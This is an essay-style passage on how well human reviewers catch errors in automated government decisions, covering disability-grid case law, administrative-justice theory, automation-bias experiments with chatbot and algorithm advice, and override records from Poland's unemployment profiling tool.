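Campbell's capacity for work was in doubt, though her age was not. Light work involves lifting up to 20 pounds at times and up to 10 pounds often. One doctor had written that she could return to "light-duty work". Another reported that she could lift no more than 10 pounds, but the judge rejected that report. When Campbell told him that her doctor had warned her not to lift weights, he replied "Uh-huh" and did not ask how much she could lift. If he had limited her to sedentary work, she would have been classified as disabled under the same grid.

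### Why the Supreme Court upheld it

A federal appeals court ruled for Campbell, a disability claimant, because the government had not named specific jobs she could do. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling in *Heckler v. Campbell* (1983). Justice Lewis Powell divided the disability decision into two questions. What Campbell could do was a fact about her, and she was entitled to a hearing on it. Whether the economy had jobs for people with her abilities was the same question for every similar claimant, so the government could answer it once, through rulemaking. Agencies normally publish a proposed rule and consider public comments before adopting it.

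Powell also considered efficiency. People filed about 2.3 million disability claims in fiscal year 1981, and more than a quarter of a million needed a hearing. He saw no reason to argue about the national job market at each hearing.

The Court also relied on the grid's limits. Claimants could offer evidence that a rule did not fit them, and judges were not to apply the age bands mechanically in borderline cases. Judges also had to consider individually any limitations that the grid did not cover, such as a mental illness. The Court noted that two earlier cases upholding general rules had also involved schemes that let applicants argue for an exception. The English judges required something close to this in *British Oxygen*.

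All nine justices accepted the grid, but two criticised the hearing. Justice William Brennan wrote that the judge had a duty to explore the relevant facts, especially with a claimant who had little education and limited English. Justice Thurgood Marshall would have sent the case back, because nobody had told Campbell, who had no lawyer, that her claim depended on her capacity for "light work" or explained the term. By then a later application by Campbell had succeeded, and the official who granted it had considered emotional problems that the first judge had not explored.

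Checking only the final step of a decision can reveal little. In Campbell's case, a reviewer who confirmed that the judge had read the right row would have found no error. Discovering the problem would have required questioning the finding about her strength, and probably talking to her.

Powell's argument also assumes that the general facts remain true. According to Government Executive's *Social Security occupational data update appears stalled after agency drops regulatory overhaul* (2025), the agency still uses occupational data last updated in 1991, despite spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a replacement. The update was part of a wider plan that the Trump administration abandoned in November 2025. ProPublica reported that the plan would also have removed age as a criterion in most cases. Under that rule, a claimant could no longer win by turning 55. A government can therefore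 change the outcome for a whole class of claimants by editing the table, but at least it has to do so publicly.

### Mashaw's models of administrative justice

Jerry Mashaw, a law professor, co-wrote the 1978 study of disability hearings that the Supreme Court cited on the inconsistency of vocational experts. His book *Bureaucratic Justice* (1983) describes three different models of what makes an agency's decisions acceptable.

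| | Bureaucratic rationality | Professional treatment | Moral judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Accurate decisions at low cost | Help for the client | A fair resolution of competing claims |
| Who decides | Supervised officials | A trained professional | An independent judge |
| Method | Applying rules to recorded facts | Personal examination and expert judgement | Hearing the parties and weighing what they deserve |

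In Mashaw's account, a bureaucratically rational agency tries to minimise the combined cost of making decisions and getting them wrong. Further investigation is worthwhile only while it reduces the cost of errors by more than the investigation itself costs. Under the professional treatment model, a doctor or counsellor might have examined Campbell and asked what would help her, including therapy or retraining. The moral judgment model resembles *Goldberg*, since a claimant can confront the evidence and be heard by someone impartial.

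Mashaw found each model coherent and attractive, but argued that an agency moving towards one tends to give up some of what the others offer. He thought bureaucratic rationality suited the disability programme best, and that the agency could help claimants more by improving its own management and quality control than courts could by reviewing individual cases.

The models help explain why people disagree about whether a review was adequate. An agency that rechecks a random sample of decisions may serve accuracy well, but a claimant who wanted a hearing will feel that nobody listened. An insurer that employs a physician to sign refusals appears to offer professional treatment, but the patient does not receive it if the physician neither examines them nor reads the record. Even under bureaucratic rationality, sign-off is not enough, because an agency cannot minimise the cost of errors it does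 not measure.

### From social worker to clerk

William Simon, also a law professor, was less hopeful about rule-bound administration. His article *Legality, Bureaucracy, and Class in the Welfare System* (1983) traced changes in Aid to Families with Dependent Children, the main programme at issue in *Goldberg*. Social workers once had wide discretion in judging a family's needs, and some used it to pry into recipients' homes and morals. Lawyers for the poor attacked this discretion and pressed for benefits based on definite rules.

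Simon argued that the reforms went further than their supporters had intended. Legislators and administrators turned entitlements into detailed rules, managers tightened their control over staff, and agencies replaced social workers with lower-paid clerical workers. These workers collected documents and applied the rules to them, with little authority to respond when the result made no sense and little reason to feel responsible for it. Recipients faced less moralising but more paperwork, and someone entitled to help could lose it over a missing form.

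Simon's account differs from Merton's, in which officials become attached to rules through training and careers. In Simon's, clerks may see that a rule is defeating its purpose but have no power to act. Simon wanted lawyers to take professional judgement more seriously as a safeguard for claimants. But giving discretion to sympathetic workers also gives it to prejudiced ones, as the Dutch scholarship officers showed.

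### Rules written in code

The clerks Simon described did work that agencies could later give to computers. In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the law professor Danielle Citron argued that automating this work removed a protection on which US administrative law depended. An agency must give a person notice and a chance to be heard when it decides their case, and it must usually let the public comment when it makes a general rule. Automated systems do both at once, and Citron argued that neither set of safeguards works properly for them.

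Her main example was Colorado's benefits system. Between September 2004 and April 2007, programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into it. One applied income and asset limits that no law authorised, and so denied patients with breast or cervical cancer Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Another gave food stamps to students who did not qualify. The system made hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions, and caseworkers entered fictitious data to get around its errors.

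Like Bovens and Zouridis, Citron regarded writing such code as a form of policymaking. The Supreme Court let officials apply the disability grid without proving its factual basis at every hearing because the agency had already put the grid through rulemaking. Colorado's programmers had not put their rules through any comparable process. Citron also reported that information technology specialists in Massachusetts had talked officials out of benefit policies that would be hard to automate, so code can shape policy before the policy is written.

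Hearings may not catch errors in automated decisions. Citron argued that hearing officers tend to presume that a computer is right, and that some systems keep no record of the facts and rules behind a decision. An expert could examine the code, but Citron expected courts applying the *Mathews* test to reject this as too expensive. Suppose an expert charges $50,000 to trace an error that costs each affected claimant $2,000. In a single case, the fee is 25 times the sum at stake. If the error affects 1,000 people, their total loss is $2 million, or 40 times the fee. Finding the error is worthwhile if the total loss exceeds the fee, but a judge hearing one claim may be inclined to count only that claimant's loss.

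A court could consider everyone an error affects, since the justices in *Mathews* looked at cases in general. But a claimant seldom has evidence of how many others the error has harmed. Citron therefore wanted agencies to test their systems and keep records that let people trace each decision, instead of leaving claimants to find the faults through appeals.

Later research suggests that she put too much of the blame on programmers. In *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur (2025) compared a Polish algorithm for sorting unemployed people into three groups with the law it was supposed to apply. They found that the algorithm differed from the law much more than translation into code required, and traced the differences largely to the labour ministry and the employment services. Testing can reveal a programmer's mistake, but officials who chose to depart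 from the law already know what the code does, so someone outside the agency has to be able to compare the code with the statute.

In *The Automated Administrative State* (2021), Ryan Calo and Citron extended the argument from claimants' rights to agencies' authority. Legislatures delegate power to agencies partly because agency staff have expertise and can adapt to circumstances. Calo and Citron argued that an agency undermines this justification when it uses automation that removes those qualities, though they accepted automation that strengthens them.

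### Whether a decision requires a mental process

Citron assumed that automated systems make decisions. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Federal Court of Australia had to consider whether a computer-generated letter was a decision. Joseph Pintarich owed about A$1.16 million, including roughly A$335,000 in interest, and asked the tax office to cancel the interest. The statute allowed this in several situations, including where special circumstances made it "fair and reasonable".

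An officer with authority to decide the request entered information into a template for bulk letters. According to the resulting letter, the tax office agreed to accept A$839,115.43, a "payout figure" that included interest. Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. The officer had not read the letter before it went out. He later testified that he had not yet decided about the interest and had wrongly believed that he lacked the authority. In 2016, the tax office agreed to cancel only a small part of the interest.

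All three judges read the letter as an offer to settle the whole debt, but Justices Moshinsky and Derrington ruled for the tax office. They held that a decision generally requires someone to reach a conclusion through a mental process and then express it in an outward act. The letter was an outward act, but no authorised person had reached a conclusion about the interest. They acknowledged that the result might seem unfair but thought such cases would be rare.

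Justice Kerr disagreed. He would have asked whether the officer was acting within the agency's normal practices and whether the outside world would see the result as a decision. If the officer had dictated one letter and signed a mistyped version without checking it, Kerr thought, the agency would have been bound, and he saw no difference if the error came from a template. Otherwise an agency could disown a letter by claiming that its officer had privately intended something else. He added that automated systems already made bulk decisions for several government departments, so the law could not keep treating human thought as essential to a decision.

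Under the majority's test, an agency might withdraw a favourable automated letter about benefits, even if the claimant had relied on it, because no person had reached a conclusion. A claimant might equally argue that an automated refusal has no legal effect. For Kerr, a caseworker who clicks "refuse" without reading the file has plainly made a decision, though a court might still overturn it. For the majority, the answer would depend on whether the click expressed any conclusion about the claim.

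*Pintarich* left much of this open because it involved an officer who had postponed a decision, not a system designed to work without an officer. The High Court refused to hear a further appeal in October 2018 (The Tax Institute, 2018), so it never ruled on the question. Parliament can also settle the matter by statute. Kerr cited a business names law under which a computer program's decision counts as the agency's own, and Australian social security law has a similar provision. After the royal commission on Robodebt, an unlawful automated debt scheme, the Attorney-General's Department began consulting in November 2024 on a general framework for automated decisions. A provision that treats a program's output as an official's decision gives claimants a definite decision to appeal, but it does not require anyone to consider their case.

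## Experiments on whether people catch wrong automated advice

Even where the law requires a person to consider each case, that person may not notice when the software is wrong. Office records seldom show how often this happens. In an experiment, however, researchers can choose which advice is wrong, measure how often people correct it, and compare people who saw the advice with people who worked without it.

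### Errors of omission and commission

Much of the early research concerned aviation. In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick used a simulated flight task to study two mistakes people make with automated aids. An error of omission is a failure to act because the aid gave no warning, although other instruments showed a problem. An error of commission is following the aid's advice when other instruments contradict it. In a benefits office, a caseworker who overlooks undeclared wages because the software did not flag them makes an error of omission. A caseworker makes an error of commission by confirming the software's refusal for excess income when a payslip in the file shows that the income was lower.

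*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) describes two causes that psychologists have proposed for automation bias: people believe that automated systems are superior, and they avoid the effort of finding and weighing evidence. The bias was well known in aviation and health care, but Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no systematic evidence of how common it was among public officials.

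The closest earlier work concerned criminal justice. In 2019, Ben Green and Yiling Chen gave lay participants details of US arrests and asked them to predict reoffending, with or without an algorithm's risk score. Participants followed the score more closely when it rated a Black defendant as high risk or a white defendant as low risk. This suggests selective adherence, or following automated advice mainly when it fits a prior belief or stereotype. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc point out that such studies didn't compare the algorithm with a human adviser or give participants separate evidence against the score. Without that evidence, the studies couldn't show whether people would abandon the score when they had reason to.

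### Language-model advice in benefits work

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports a mid-2025 test of 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles, who help people apply for benefits but do not decide claims. They answered 45 multiple-choice questions about SNAP, based on errors recorded in the programme's quality control data. One question was whether a client could deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment, which only elderly or disabled clients can do.

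A control group of 31 caseworkers answered without suggestions, and the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers had fixed these suggestions in advance to create ten versions of the chatbot, which were right between 53% and 100% of the time. The control group got 49% of the questions right, compared with the 20–25% expected from guessing. Caseworkers with the least accurate chatbots (53–73%) scored 57%, and those with the most accurate (96–100%) scored 76%.

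To isolate the effect of a wrong suggestion, the researchers looked at the 35 questions on which at least some participants had seen one. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| | No suggestion | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (4 questions) | 75% | 85% | 30% |
| Medium (11 questions) | 54% | 79% | 22% |
| Hard (20 questions) | 22% | 68% | 13% |
| All 35 questions | 38% | 73% | 19% |

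The correction rate was therefore about 19%, half the share of questions that caseworkers answered correctly without a suggestion. Accuracy fell most on easy questions, where most people would have known the answer, though there were only four of these.

Caseworkers also rejected good advice. Even when every suggestion was correct, they got only 65% of the hard questions right. As the chatbot's accuracy rose beyond about 80%, caseworkers' accuracy improved less and less, which Gosciak and colleagues call an "AI underreliance plateau".

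These figures give a rough idea of when review would help. Suppose a chatbot is right on a share *a* of questions like these 35. After caseworkers have seen its suggestions, the share of right answers is

0.73*a* + 0.19(1 − *a*).

If *a*, the share of the chatbot's suggestions that were right, is above about 35%, caseworkers' accuracy with the chatbot is higher than the 38% they managed alone, so even a poor chatbot would have helped them. But if *a* is above about 41%, accepting every suggestion would have produced more right answers than letting caseworkers choose.

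The calculation assumes that people treat a suggestion the same way however good the chatbot is overall. The experiment partly supports this. Caseworkers said they followed about 70% of suggestions, and their agreement did not differ significantly between good and bad chatbots. The correlation between the chatbot's perceived and actual accuracy was only 0.04.

The test was harder than ordinary work in some ways. The researchers asked participants not to look anything up. Only 4% of participants were very familiar with the material, and 37% failed a demanding attention check. State eligibility workers have more training in SNAP and can consult the policy manual, so they might catch more errors, but they would also have other cases to finish that day.

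*Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller trial with eight adjudicators who actually decide unemployment benefit claims in Colorado. When a worker and an employer disagree about why a job ended, an adjudicator sends them questions before deciding. The researchers built a tool that suggested topics and drafted these questions, using a small language model that could run inside the state's secure systems. Adjudicators could edit, delete or add questions.

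The adjudicators worked through past claims, using the tool every other week. Six quality assurance staff and senior managers then compared pairs of drafts without knowing which had been written with the tool. They found no clear difference in quality, and the tool saved an average of only four seconds per draft, which could easily have been chance. Yet all eight adjudicators had rated the tool useful, so an agency that relied on a satisfaction survey would have reached the wrong conclusion about its effect.

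Magesh and colleagues also compared the trial drafts with the questions the agency had originally sent. The reviewers preferred the adjudicators' unaided drafts in 56% of comparisons and the originals in 26%. The eight adjudicators may have been unusually skilled, or helped by working without a backlog. They may also have taken more care because they knew researchers were studying them (a Hawthorne effect). Any of these would make staff look more careful in a trial than they are in ordinary work.

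The Colorado researchers did not plant errors in the drafts, so their results cannot show what share of errors adjudicators corrected. All eight adjudicators said it was important to edit the drafts, which suggests they were reading them. Neither trial involved physicians reviewing medical claims, who may know more about the subject but have less time for each case.

### Three Dutch studies with the evidence in plain view

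People caught far more questionable advice in Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's experiments in the Netherlands. Participants acted as members of a school board and chose which of three new teachers to let go. For each teacher, they saw a short written evaluation by a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance. Some participants read that a machine-learning algorithm had produced the scores, and others that consultants had. Both groups read that the scores were 95% accurate.

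In every case, one teacher had the lowest score, a 4, but a different teacher had the worst written evaluation. Participants who let the low-scoring teacher go were therefore following the score over the written evaluations.

The first two studies, in February and March 2020, used members of the public, who can sit on Dutch school boards. The third, in February 2021, used civil servants. In the second and third studies, the researchers also gave the lowest-scoring teacher either a typical Dutch surname or the Moroccan surname El Amrani. The table shows the share of participants who let her go. The last two rows cover only participants of Dutch descent.

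| | Study 1: public (605 people) | Study 2: public (904 people) | Study 3: civil servants (1,345 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score from algorithm | 11.5% | 10.8% | 4.8% |
| Score from consultants | 11.9% | 9.5% | 8.6% |
| Teacher with Dutch name | not compared | 8.6% | 8.3% |
| Teacher with Moroccan name | not compared | 12.3% | 5.0% |

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no general automation bias. Members of the public followed the algorithm about as often as they followed the consultants, and civil servants followed it less often than they followed the consultants. The researchers defined the bias as deferring more to an algorithm than to a human expert, so their test would miss people who deferred equally to both. But few participants deferred to either. Roughly nine in ten rejected the score, even though they had read that it was highly accurate.

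The second study did show selective adherence, since participants were more likely to act on a low score when the teacher had a Moroccan name, but the evidence is fairly weak. The result was statistically significant only on a one-sided test, which looks for a difference only in the predicted direction. It lost significance when the researchers excluded people who had misread the task. Most of the gap also came from participants who believed that consultants had produced the score. Of these, 6.2% let the teacher go when the name was Dutch and 12.9% when it was Moroccan. Among participants who saw an algorithm's score, the figures were 10.6% and 11.6%. This difference between consultants and algorithm could be due to chance, but the study offers little evidence that people use software's advice in particular to act on a stereotype.

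The pattern reversed among the civil servants, who were less likely to let the teacher with the Moroccan name go. They took part weeks after the Dutch government resigned over the childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority used an algorithm that treated nationality as a sign of risk. A third of them mentioned the case when the researchers asked for an example of a public algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made the civil servants more alert to discrimination, but acknowledge that they may also have wanted to appear unprejudiced, especially because the invitation came from a panel with links to the government.

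No civil servants took part before the scandal, so the studies can't separate the effect of the job from the effect of the news. One comparison points to the news. Among the 498 civil servants who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, 6.9% followed the algorithm and 8.8% followed the consultants, a difference that could be due to chance. If the news changed how officials treated the advice, the effect may fade as they forget the scandal.

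### Advice that fits what the reviewer already thinks

Prior beliefs about a case can come from professional training and experience as well as from stereotypes. *Just like I thought* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) reports an experiment in which a mock system advised 124 Dutch police officers on how to fence off the area around a crime. Each officer worked through three similar scenarios. The researchers varied whether the advice matched the officers' professional intuition and whether it came with an explanation.

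Officers trusted and followed advice that matched their intuition, and explaining the advice made no difference. Selten and colleagues argue that this helps when an officer with sound judgement rejects a bad recommendation, but it also means that good advice will not correct an officer's poor judgement. By the same reasoning, a benefits investigator who already suspects a claimant may accept a false fraud flag without checking it, but investigate a flag on someone who seems honest.

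Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct discriminatory advice (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). They recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose one applicant from each pair. The applicants were real people who had earlier done arithmetic or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals' pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

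About a third of the professionals decided without a model's grades. Another third saw grades from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw grades from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which model they had and warned the generic group that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Despite the warning, participants were no less likely to follow the generic model than the fair one. Those who decided alone slightly favoured women. With the fair model this preference disappeared, and with the generic model participants favoured men. The generic model also increased discrimination against Italians, and the fair model did not remove the existing nationality bias.

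Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. An organisation that looked only at the override rate would have concluded that these reviewers were highly independent, yet the software's bias still affected their decisions.

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that participants followed the generic model more often when it agreed with their own preferences. Their statistical results only partly support this. Participants' stated preferences affected their choices about as much with either model as without one. This is evidence that reviewers bring their own biases to a decision, but not that software strengthens those biases.

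The payment scheme also gave participants a reason to accept discriminatory advice, because most would have earned more by following either model completely. In follow-up interviews with 13 of them, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override. A claims reviewer whose employer saves money on each refusal could face a similar conflict, even after noticing the bias.

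### Missing the largest errors

Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, found that people intervened least where the software was furthest from the truth, which is where they should intervene most for human review to work well. The 292 participants in Switzerland, most of them students, predicted how US high school students had ranked in a mathematics test. They used nine facts about each student, including family background, favourite subject and career plans.

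Participants first chose whether to receive predictions from a statistical model or from another person. The researchers had matched the two so that their predictions never differed by more than two percentiles, and told participants that each was wrong by 15 to 20 percentiles on average. Some participants had to submit the prediction they received, while others could adjust it. Participants could earn 15 Swiss francs for a prediction within five percentiles of the truth.

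Participants who could not make changes chose the model 66% of the time. Those who could adjust the result chose it 7 percentage points more often and felt more confident in their predictions, but their adjustments made the predictions less accurate overall. They were less likely to change predictions with large errors than those with small ones, and when they did change the worst predictions, they tended to make smaller adjustments. This happened whether the prediction came from the model or from a person.

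A likely reason is that participants had no evidence beyond the profile the model had used. Suppose a student came near the top, but the profile suggests average ability. The misleading profile leads the model to predict an average rank, which is a large error, but a person reading the same profile finds the prediction reasonable. A caseworker who checks a refusal against only the fields the software used has the same problem.

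*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) likewise reports two experiments in which wrong advice affected participants' judgements of defendants. A policy brief by Walter (2023) cites an online experiment by Biermann and colleagues (2022) in which participants could not identify and improve wrong recommendations. Practice alone may not solve the problem, since researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine reported that people in their experiment did not learn to disregard poor advice over several rounds, even after an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

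### Why the results conflict

Green concluded in 2022 that the vast majority of research suggests people cannot reliably oversee algorithms. Most participants in the Dutch school board studies rejected the score, which is hard to reconcile with that conclusion, but they also had a written evaluation beside the score that plainly pointed the other way. Participants in the Swiss experiment could check the prediction only against the profile behind it, and the Los Angeles caseworkers had only their own knowledge to go on. Visible counter-evidence is probably the most important difference between these studies. If so, reviewers' chances of catching an error depend heavily on what their screen shows.

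It is less clear whether expertise helps people catch wrong advice. In Los Angeles, years of experience were only weakly associated with better answers. By contrast, *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) found, in a field experiment with 19,545 applications, that showing university admissions officers a more favourable score barely changed an applicant's chances. The officers also had essays, recommendation letters and other material to read, which may explain the result as much as their expertise does. Because admissions decisions have no agreed right answer, the experiment also can't show whether ignoring the score led to better decisions.

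Trust in the technology may matter too. Pilots have good reason to rely on their equipment because it is nearly always right. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that their participants were more sceptical because most had little experience of successful public algorithms, and the civil servants had just heard about a disastrous one.

Time limits and stakes could make officials better or worse than the participants at catching wrong advice. A reviewer with two minutes for a file may accept the output because checking it takes too long. Participants in these experiments could lose a small bonus at most, while an official's mistake can leave a family without food. That could make the official more careful, but an official who fears blame may find it safer to agree with the computer. The Colorado adjudicators worked without a backlog, and nobody in the Dutch studies had to answer for dismissing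 a real teacher.

These explanations come from comparing studies that differ in many ways. A stronger test would give the same caseworkers the same wrong outputs, randomly varying whether the contradictory document appeared on screen and how long they had to decide.

### What changes over months of routine work

Errors are much more common in most of these experiments than they would be in a well-run office. In the Los Angeles test, the weakest chatbots gave wrong suggestions on 12 to 21 of 45 questions, or at least one in four. If only 2% of automated refusals were wrong, a caseworker who reviewed 60 a day would see about six wrong refusals in a five-day week, among 294 correct ones. After months of this, the caseworker may agree out of habit and stop looking for errors, and a test that lasts an hour or so cannot show whether this happens.

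Alon-Barkat and Busuioc expect that officials could become more deferential as they gain experience of systems that perform well. But caseworkers can also lose interest in software. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* reports that use of the Los Angeles chatbot tended to decline during a 14-week pilot that was part of its evaluation. Nava, which developed the chatbot, found that some staff forgot about it because they checked benefits only once or twice a month, while others felt they already knew the answer. Unlike a reviewer whose screen opens with a completed refusal, these staff could stop using the chatbot because it was optional.

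The experiments also leave out the office pressures that sociologists described, such as managers who count completed cases. These pressures could make correction rates lower in real offices than in the experiments. But a caseworker may be able to phone the claimant, ask a colleague or request a missing document, and most participants could do none of these things.

These researchers also rarely tested errors of omission. They nearly always gave participants a recommendation to accept or reject, so the results provide little evidence about the claims that software passes over when it selects cases for investigation.

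## Override records from employment and welfare offices

Office records show what staff did with automated results over months of ordinary work, which those experiments did not cover. A well-documented set comes from Poland, where local employment offices used software from 2014 to 2019 to sort unemployed people into three groups, or "profiles". The profile determined which training, subsidised jobs and other help a person could apply for. Clerks had the final say on the profile but rarely changed the software's result.

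### How the Polish tool sorted people

Poland's labour ministry began work on profiling in 2012, when the country had more than 2 million registered unemployed people. Employment offices could not help most of them. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur report that fewer than 13 in 100 received a place on an employment programme in 2011. The law gave priority to groups at particular risk, but these made up about 90% of the unemployed, so in practice staff chose whom to help. The ministry wanted more uniform choices but had no direct authority over the offices, which belonged to local government. It could still propose laws and develop the offices' software.

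The tool used 24 data points. Eight came from the person's existing record, including age, sex, education and time out of work. A clerk collected the other 16 in an interview, asking questions and ticking answers from a list the person could not see. The software gave each answer between 0 and 8 points, with more points for answers that supposedly made someone harder to employ. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?* ("Are the algorithms misleading?"), give examples: 7 points for speaking no foreign language, 6 for at least two years without work and 5 for being over 50.

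The software added up the points on two scales, "distance from the labour market" and "readiness" to enter or return to it. It then weighted the totals, compared the result with fixed boundaries and recommended a profile. It followed fixed rules and did not use machine learning.

| | Profile I | Profile II | Profile III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended for | Active people likely to find work soon | People who need support | People far from the labour market |
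| Help allowed | Mainly job placement; other help if justified | The full range, including training, internships and subsidised work | Special programmes or outsourced services, where available |
| Share of the unemployed, 2015–2019 | About 2% | 63–68% | 29–35% |

Anyone who refused profiling lost their unemployed status and the free public health insurance that came with it. People in profile III had few duties but little prospect of help, because few offices ran the special programmes. Poland's Supreme Audit Office later concluded that the lack of support had helped keep people in this group unemployed.

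### What clerks changed

AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that early statistics showed clerks overriding the result in just under 1% of cases. According to ministry data cited by Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues, the override rate was 0.58% in the first half-year. More than half of the clerks (51.7%) changed no profiles, and in 32% of offices nobody changed any. Clerks probably made more changes in later years, but according to Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur the rate stayed below 4%.

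These rates limit how many errors clerks could have corrected. If one profile in ten was wrong, clerks corrected at most 5.8% of the wrong profiles in the first half-year, and fewer than 40% even at the highest override rate.

But nobody could say how many profiles were wrong. The tool was supposed to measure each person's "employment potential", a hidden trait that its developers never defined consistently. They did not test whether the scores were related to anything outside the questionnaire, such as finding a job. They relied on Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely the answers to a set of questions correlate. When alpha was too low, they changed the points. For the readiness scale, alpha rose from 0.395 in the pilot to above 0.7, the usual threshold for an acceptable scale. Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues call this "torturing" the data, because the points no longer had to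 reflect how much each factor affected a person's chances of work.

The ministry also treated clerks' acceptance of the tool's results as evidence that it worked. In its internal reports, it proposed relying on clerks' intuition and treating each correction as a sign of a wrong result, so few corrections would mean few wrong results. Yet the ministry acknowledged in one of those reports that clerks avoided making corrections.

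### Why clerks who disliked the tool accepted its results

Flaszyńska (2020) reports in *Profilowanie pomocy dla osoby bezrobotnej* that in a 2016 ministry survey of 327 offices, 44.6% answered that profiling did not help them direct support better and 80.1% wanted the rules changed. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022) found that clerks' reluctance to override a tool they disliked depended partly on national policy, how each office was managed and working conditions.

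A clerk who changed a profile had to type a justification, and the ministry could see the change in the system, while accepting the profile left no such record. According to Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *Changing social citizenship through information technology* (2018), the software displayed a warning, highlighted in green, that it registered all changes of profile. AlgorithmWatch notes that clerks also feared trouble from their supervisors if someone later questioned the decision.

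Client counsellors, the clerks who conducted the interviews, had little time to justify a different profile. In 2014, each was responsible for an average of 234 unemployed people. One understaffed office processed 60 to 70 people a day. Nationally, the average interview took 5.2 minutes in December 2014, or about 20 seconds for each of the 16 questions. In 2015, 69% of interviews took no more than four minutes.

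The ministry's handbook allowed clerks to override the result if they sensed a discrepancy between a person's attitude and answers. This narrow purpose made the override mainly a check on the client's honesty. The handbook would have offered less encouragement to a clerk who believed the client but doubted the scoring.

Clients could not make up for this by objecting, because they had no right to appeal against their profile, and some did not know they had one. One man said the clerk had simply started asking questions, and he asked the researchers what the three profiles were.

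Accepting profile III could also save clerks work. In one office, they met people in profile II as often as once a week and people in profile III as rarely as twice a year, so moving someone from profile III to profile II would add appointments. One clerk there welcomed profile III because "I don't have to take care of them" and she could spend the time on people she was able to help. She believed that many people in profile III had registered only for health insurance, so her reasoning was not necessarily selfish.

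Flaszyńska places more of the responsibility on staff and their training. She points out that the clerks who complained that a profile kept them from helping someone had the power to change the profile. In her view, many treated profiling as a bureaucratic duty, partly because the ministry had not stressed enough that the tool should support their judgement. This resembles Merton's account of officials who lose sight of a rule's purpose. The length of the interviews also fits Lipsky's emphasis on caseload.

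In November 2014 the ministry announced measures to make overriding easier and encourage corrections, including a list of ready-made justifications. The list should have removed most of the effort of writing a justification. The override rate appears to have risen but stayed below 4%, which suggests that writing was not the only obstacle. The ministry did not introduce the list in some offices before others, so its effect is hard to isolate.

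### Changing the answers instead

A clerk who wanted a different profile could influence the score by choosing which answers to tick, without overriding the software. The questions sounded open-ended, but each had a fixed list of answers. Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues surveyed one randomly chosen clerk in each of 190 offices in 2019. Of these clerks, 61% said that at least half of their interviews involved a situation the list did not cover, and 82% said they reworded the questions in at least half of their interviews.

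Homelessness was one such situation. Clerks had to record what made it hard for a person to take a job, but the list of 22 reasons did not include homelessness. Some clerks ticked the nearest answer. One chose "too much competition" if she thought the lack of an address put employers off, and "lack of job search skills and self-presentation" if she thought the problem was hygiene. Others asked further questions until they found a listed reason, such as poor health. Still others made sure the person ended up in profile III whatever the score.

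Clerks had a similar choice when an answer was conditional. Someone might agree to commute for more than an hour and a half each way, but only for good pay. The clerk had to decide whether to count that person as ready to commute, which the software treated as a sign of a good attitude. Some clerks skipped questions when they thought they already knew the answer.

Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur report that clerks sometimes entered data to influence the result, and according to AlgorithmWatch, some adjusted the outcome to what the unemployed person wanted. Clerks who ticked the nearest answer, however, may not have been aiming for a particular profile.

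Suppose, to simplify, that the software uses a single total and recommends profile III for scores of 40 or more. A client scores 42, but the clerk thinks she would benefit from training that only profile II allows. The clerk can override the recommendation and explain why, or untick a doubtful answer worth 3 points.

| | Clerk overrides | Clerk changes an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Final score | 42 | 39 |
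| Software's recommendation | Profile III | Profile II |
| Client's profile | Profile II | Profile II |
| Entry in the log | Changed, with a justification | Accepted |

The client gets the same help whether the clerk overrides the recommendation or changes an answer so that the software recommends something else. An override count misses the changed answer, because the software's final recommendation already matches the clerk's decision. The developers would also have received altered answers when they used the records to adjust the tool.

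In the 2019 survey, 18% of clerks said they always corrected a profile that seemed wrong to them, 40% said they usually did, and 33% said they rarely or never did. If clerks corrected half of the profiles they doubted on average, an override rate below 4% would mean they doubted fewer than 8% of results, which is surprisingly few for a tool so many offices wanted to change. Workarounds might help explain this, because clerks who had already adjusted the answers used for a profile would have had less reason to doubt the result. Clerks may also have overstated how often they made corrections, or objected more to the limits on help than to the way the tool sorted people.

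The 2014 regulation, *rozporzadzenie w sprawie profilowania pomocy dla bezrobotnego*, also allowed an office to set a new profile if the person's situation changed while they were following their action plan. A clerk who regretted accepting a result could wait for such a change and then set a new profile, without necessarily overruling the software.

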